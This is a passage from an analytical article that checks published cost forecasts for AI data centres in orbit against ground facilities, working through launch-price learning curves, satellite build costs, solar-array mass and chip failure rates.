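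To reach $200 per kilogram at that rate, SpaceX would have to launch another 370,000 tonnes. That is almost ten doublings, which would leave the price at 11% of its starting level. If each Starship carried 200 tonnes, about 180 launches a year would reach that total by around 2035. SpaceX's design target for the current version is 100 tonnes, which would double the number of launches needed. Forethought reports that US regulators have so far approved sites for 145 Starship launches a year.

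The researchers got learning rates between 18% and 24%, depending on which data they used. Over the same ten doublings, an 18% rate gives a price of about $255 and a 24% rate gives about $120. If SpaceX launched only 104,000 tonnes more, the price at a 20% rate would be about $300.

The starting point matters more, and there is now enough history to check it. SpaceX has launched about 7,400 tonnes, according to a figure from its prospectus reported by Fortune, which is at least 4.2 doublings from 400 tonnes. On Google's curve, the price should already have fallen to about $700 per kilogram, but Falcon Heavy's list price is still $1,520.

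SpaceX's costs may well have kept falling with experience. Bain's estimate of $600 would fit the curve, and a company with few competitors doesn't have to pass its savings on. But Google fitted the curve to prices, which are what it would have to pay to launch its satellites. If the curve is restarted from $1,520 and 7,400 tonnes, the price would reach $200 only after about 4 million tonnes, 11 times as much as Google calculated.

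Past prices also fell in steps, when SpaceX introduced a new rocket, so the curve reflects a change of product as much as accumulated practice. Harper cites a study in the journal *PNAS Nexus* that found a similar learning rate, 21.2%, across 4,405 launches by all countries since 1960. That average includes long periods without progress. By NASA's figures, the Saturn V moon rocket cost about $5,200 per kilogram and the later Space Shuttle cost $61,700.

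Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also estimated Starship's cost from its parts, fuel and expected reuse. They got about $460 per kilogram with no reuse, under $60 if the parts fly ten times, and under $15 if they fly a hundred times. If SpaceX kept a 75% margin, a cost of $60 would mean a price of $240. This estimate is a better basis for a forecast than the curve because it shows that getting the cost below $60 requires ten flights per rocket, which anyone will be able to check.

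Google chose $200 per kilogram because launch would then cost about as much as electricity does on the ground. Its example is a Starlink satellite that weighs 575 kg, produces about 28 kilowatts and lasts five years. Launching it at that price costs about $810 per kilowatt per year, while American data centres pay $570 to $3,000 for power. The comparison leaves out the cost of the satellite and the chips. It also uses a communications satellite, which weighs only about 20 kg per kilowatt because it doesn't need to cool a dense load of computers.

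### Turyshev's condition

*Orbital Data Centers* (2026), by Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, adds the cost of building the satellite. Turyshev first worked out the mass needed for each kilowatt that reaches the computers, for a satellite with one megawatt of computing.

| Part | Mass per kilowatt |
|---|---|
| Solar array | 16.9 kg |
| Radiators | 12.5 kg |
| Structure, propulsion, communications, shielding and so on | 5–30 kg |
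| Total | 34–59 kg |

The radiators are needed because space has no air to carry heat away. Raising their temperature from 350 to 385 kelvin would cut the required area by about a third in ideal conditions, but the chips would have to tolerate the extra heat.

An orbital data centre can then compete only if

(launch cost per kg + build cost per kg) × kg per kilowatt + communications + operations ≤ ground cost per kilowatt

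Turyshev uses a ground cost of $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt for buildings, cooling and electrical equipment. At 40 kg per kilowatt, an orbital data centre would match a ground cost of $20,000 per kilowatt if building and launching it cost a total of $500 per kilogram, excluding communications and operations.

| Ground cost per kilowatt | Allowed for launch and build | Left for build if launch costs $200 |
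|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $250/kg | $50/kg |
| $20,000 | $500/kg | $300/kg |
| $40,000 | $1,000/kg | $800/kg |

The allowances in the lower rows may be too high. Harper cites the property firm JLL's average of $11.3 million per megawatt for a large data centre, excluding land and computers. At that cost, the allowance is about $280 per kilogram, and a Falcon 9 launch alone costs more than ten times as much per kilogram.

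Each $1,000 per kilowatt spent on communications and operations reduces the allowance by a further $25 per kilogram. If 10% of the satellites fail each year, the cost per unit of computing delivered over five years rises by 27%. At a 20% failure rate, it rises by 58%.

The build cost should exclude the computers, although the rocket still has to lift them. The ground cost excludes AI chips and servers, which Turyshev treats as an expense common to orbital and ground data centres, so the build cost has to exclude them too. The formula doesn't make this obvious, because Turyshev's definition of the build cost covers spacecraft materials, subsystems, assembly and testing, which a reader could take to include the computers. Forethought puts computing hardware at $25,600 per kilowatt, so including it would add $640 to the build cost of every kilogram. That is more than the whole allowance in the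 first two rows of the table.

The formula also compares two purchases that last different lengths of time. A building can serve for 20 years and a satellite for about five, while the ground operator has to keep buying electricity. If a $20,000 facility lasts 20 years, $5,000 of its cost belongs to each five-year period. Electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour adds $3,500 over five years. Ignoring interest, the satellite then has to cost less than $8,500 per kilowatt, and the allowance falls from $500 to about $210 per kilogram, because the savings on electricity don't make up for replacing the satellite four times as often.

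### Forethought's list of parts

Forethought estimates the costs of the computers, solar arrays, radiators, satellite body and launch separately. It assumes that computing hardware costs $25.6 billion per gigawatt both on the ground and in orbit, so none of the difference between its scenarios comes from the computers. The totals below cover five years, with the cost of ground buildings and equipment spread over 20 years. The last column shows the total minus the cost of computing hardware.

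| Scenario | Total per gigawatt | Everything except computing |
|---|---|---|
| Ground, grid power | $37.6 billion | $12.0 billion |
| Ground, own solar and batteries | $42.5 billion | $16.9 billion |
| Ground, own solar and gas | $36.8 billion | $11.2 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $250/kg | $48.2 billion | $22.6 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $100/kg | $35.0 billion | $9.4 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $50/kg | $30.3 billion | $4.7 billion |

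Cheaper launch explains only part of the fall from $22.6 billion to $4.7 billion. Forethought also assumes that engineers cut the mass by 17% in the middle orbital scenario and by 54% in the cheapest one, and that the radiators improve.

The main disadvantage of orbit in this model is that failed chips can't be replaced. Forethought assumes that about 9% of the chips fail each year, based on Meta's experience with a large cluster on the ground. A technician on the ground can replace a dead chip and keep using its power supply and cooling. In orbit, the satellite's owner loses the use of those too, so Forethought adds 38% to the cost of everything except the chips, including launch.

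Assuming equal computing costs is a reasonable starting point, but the result is sensitive to that assumption. At $100 per kilogram, orbit is $1.8 billion cheaper than the best ground option. That advantage would disappear if chips for use in space cost 7% more than the same chips on the ground.

### A lighter array that costs more per kilogram

Forethought's figures for solar arrays show how a forecaster can go wrong by judging part of a satellite by its cost per kilogram. Cheap silicon cells lose about 8% of their output each year in orbit, so a satellite that needs one kilowatt continuously for five years has to start with about 1.6 kilowatts of panels. Forethought estimated the cost of supplying that power both with an array like those on the newest Starlink satellites and with a lighter design that packs the cells more closely.

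| Per continuous kilowatt | Starlink-type array | Lighter array | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 17.56 kg | 8.43 kg | −52% |
| Hardware cost | $1,198 | $752 | −37% |
| Hardware cost per kilogram | $68 | $89 | +31% |
| Hardware and launch at $100/kg | $2,954 | $1,595 | −46% |

The lighter array supplies power for 37% less than the heavier one before launch costs are added, and 46% less after. It costs more per kilogram, about $89 against $68, only because its mass fell by a larger percentage than its cost did. A buyer who compared prices per kilogram would therefore choose the heavier array and pay more for the power.

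Multiplying the second array's mass by the first array's $68 gives a forecast of $575, which is 24% too low. The forecast does correctly put the lighter design's cost below the first's. But both arrays are Forethought's own estimates. It derived the first from published Starlink specifications and the second by estimating how far engineers could strip an array down.

### What a satellite costs to build

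Turyshev's formula takes the build cost of the whole satellite as an input, and Starlink is the obvious source for an estimate because SpaceX launched roughly 2,500 of these satellites in 2025. If mass-produced satellites cost roughly $650 to $1,000 per kilogram, an 800 kg Starlink V2 Mini would cost about $520,000 to $800,000.

None of these figures can be traced to published accounts. *Compute System Organization for High Frequency High Order Wavefront Sensing and Control* describes $800,000 as a demonstrated build cost, but Space Odyssey Hub notes that SpaceX doesn't disclose what each satellite costs. The same site reports outside estimates of $250,000 to $1 million, depending on the generation, and a remark by Elon Musk that early satellites cost "well under $500K". The estimate closest to a company figure comes from TMF Associates, which used ratios in SpaceX's prospectus to infer a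 cost of about $2 million for the next version, the V3.

The mass is uncertain too. eoPortal gives about 300 to 800 kg for satellites of the V2 Mini class. At Google's figure of 575 kg, the same $800,000 satellite costs $1,390 per kilogram instead of $1,000.

Even so, SpaceX builds satellites far more cheaply than the makers of one-off spacecraft. The NASA missions that Gerberich and Oleson studied cost at least a few hundred times as much per kilogram, including development.

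SpaceX's cost per kilogram may not carry over to a computing satellite. Forethought points out that such a satellite would have to remove more heat, distribute more power and pack computers more densely than any satellite so far, which could raise its cost per kilogram. But much of its mass would be solar panels and radiators, whereas a Starlink satellite carries a lot of radio equipment. Forethought's figure for solar arrays is $68 to $89 per kilogram, roughly a tenth of the $650 to $1,000 quoted for a V2 Mini.

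The assumed build cost per kilogram can decide the forecast. At 40 kg per kilowatt, a build cost of $650 to $1,000 per kilogram comes to $26,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt, so an orbital data centre would cost more than a ground facility at $20,000 per kilowatt even if launch were free. Harper instead allows $8,000 per kilowatt for everything except the computers, or $193 per kilogram for a design of 41.4 kg per kilowatt. Harper says this is an assumption, because nobody has built such a system.

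Harper also keeps the $8,000 fixed for designs that weigh from 21 to 78 kg per kilowatt, whereas in Turyshev's formula the build cost rises in proportion to mass unless the user changes the cost per kilogram. Suppose a satellite weighs 40 kg per kilowatt and costs $500 per kilogram to build and $100 per kilogram to launch, or $24,000 per kilowatt in total. If engineers halve the mass, Turyshev's formula gives $12,000. If the build cost stays at $20,000, the total falls only to $22,000. The two solar arrays were an intermediate case, as the lighter one weighed 52% less and cost 37% less. Radiators or propulsion could differ, so a forecaster has to estimate the cost of the lighter design itself.

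### Why the estimates disagree

Published forecasts for data centres in orbit range from much more expensive than on the ground to somewhat cheaper. The Boston Consulting Group (BCG) is the least optimistic about the present. Tomaswick (2026), in *Can Orbital AI Data Centers Ever Beat Earth on Price?*, describes a later paper in which Turyshev compares the full cost of computing. For Forethought, the comparison below uses its cheapest ground option.

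| Forecast | Launch per kilogram | Cost of orbit compared with the ground |
|---|---|---|
| BCG, today | $1,500 | 2.5 to 3 times as much |
| Bain & Company, today | $600 | about 50% more |
| BCG, in five to ten years | about $500 | 50% to 80% more |
| Forethought | $250 | 31% more |
| Turyshev's later paper | $100 | 19% to 29% more |
| Forethought | $100 | 5% less |
| Forethought | $50 | 18% less |

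Cheaper launch explains much of the trend down the table, but not the disagreements. Forethought and Turyshev both assume launch costs of $100 per kilogram in one scenario but reach opposite conclusions. If their ground costs were the same, the gap between their estimates would be at least $8.8 billion per gigawatt. Launching 40 kg for every kilowatt would cost only $4 billion per gigawatt, so making launch free would not close the gap.

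BCG's forecast depends even less on launch. It estimates that a megawatt of computing costs $660 million to $750 million over 20 years in orbit, and $230 million to $300 million on the ground. Launch is about a fifth of the orbital figure, so without it, orbit would still cost about twice as much as the ground. AI chips are about half, or $330 million to $375 million, which is more than the whole ground data centre costs, chips included. BCG must therefore expect a data centre in orbit to use up more chips, or more expensive ones, whereas Bain and Forethought assume the same computing cost in both places. In BCG's forecast for the next five to ten years, cutting the satellite failure rate from 30% to 10% lowers the cost of orbit from 1.8 to 1.5 times that of the ground.

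Bain's figures are hard to reconcile. Bain says a gigawatt would need about 1,000 Falcon 9 launches, which could carry 23,000 tonnes at most. At $600 per kilogram, launching that much would cost $13.8 billion. But Bain also says that launch would cost more than the computing hardware, which could be true only if the hardware cost about half as much as Forethought assumes.

Turyshev's later paper includes a direct test of mass as a guide to the cost of computers. AI chips go out of date quickly, so Turyshev assumes operators replace them every four years. Operators could launch a whole new satellite each time, or send up new computer modules and keep the old solar panels. Sending only the modules cuts the mass by 43% but lowers the cost of each completed calculation by only 10%, because the new processors and memory are so expensive.

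Replacing even less is worse. If operators send up new AI chips but keep the old memory and networking, they save on launch and hardware, but the old equipment can't supply data to the chips fast enough. The system does 17% less computing than one with entirely new hardware, and each calculation costs 15% more.
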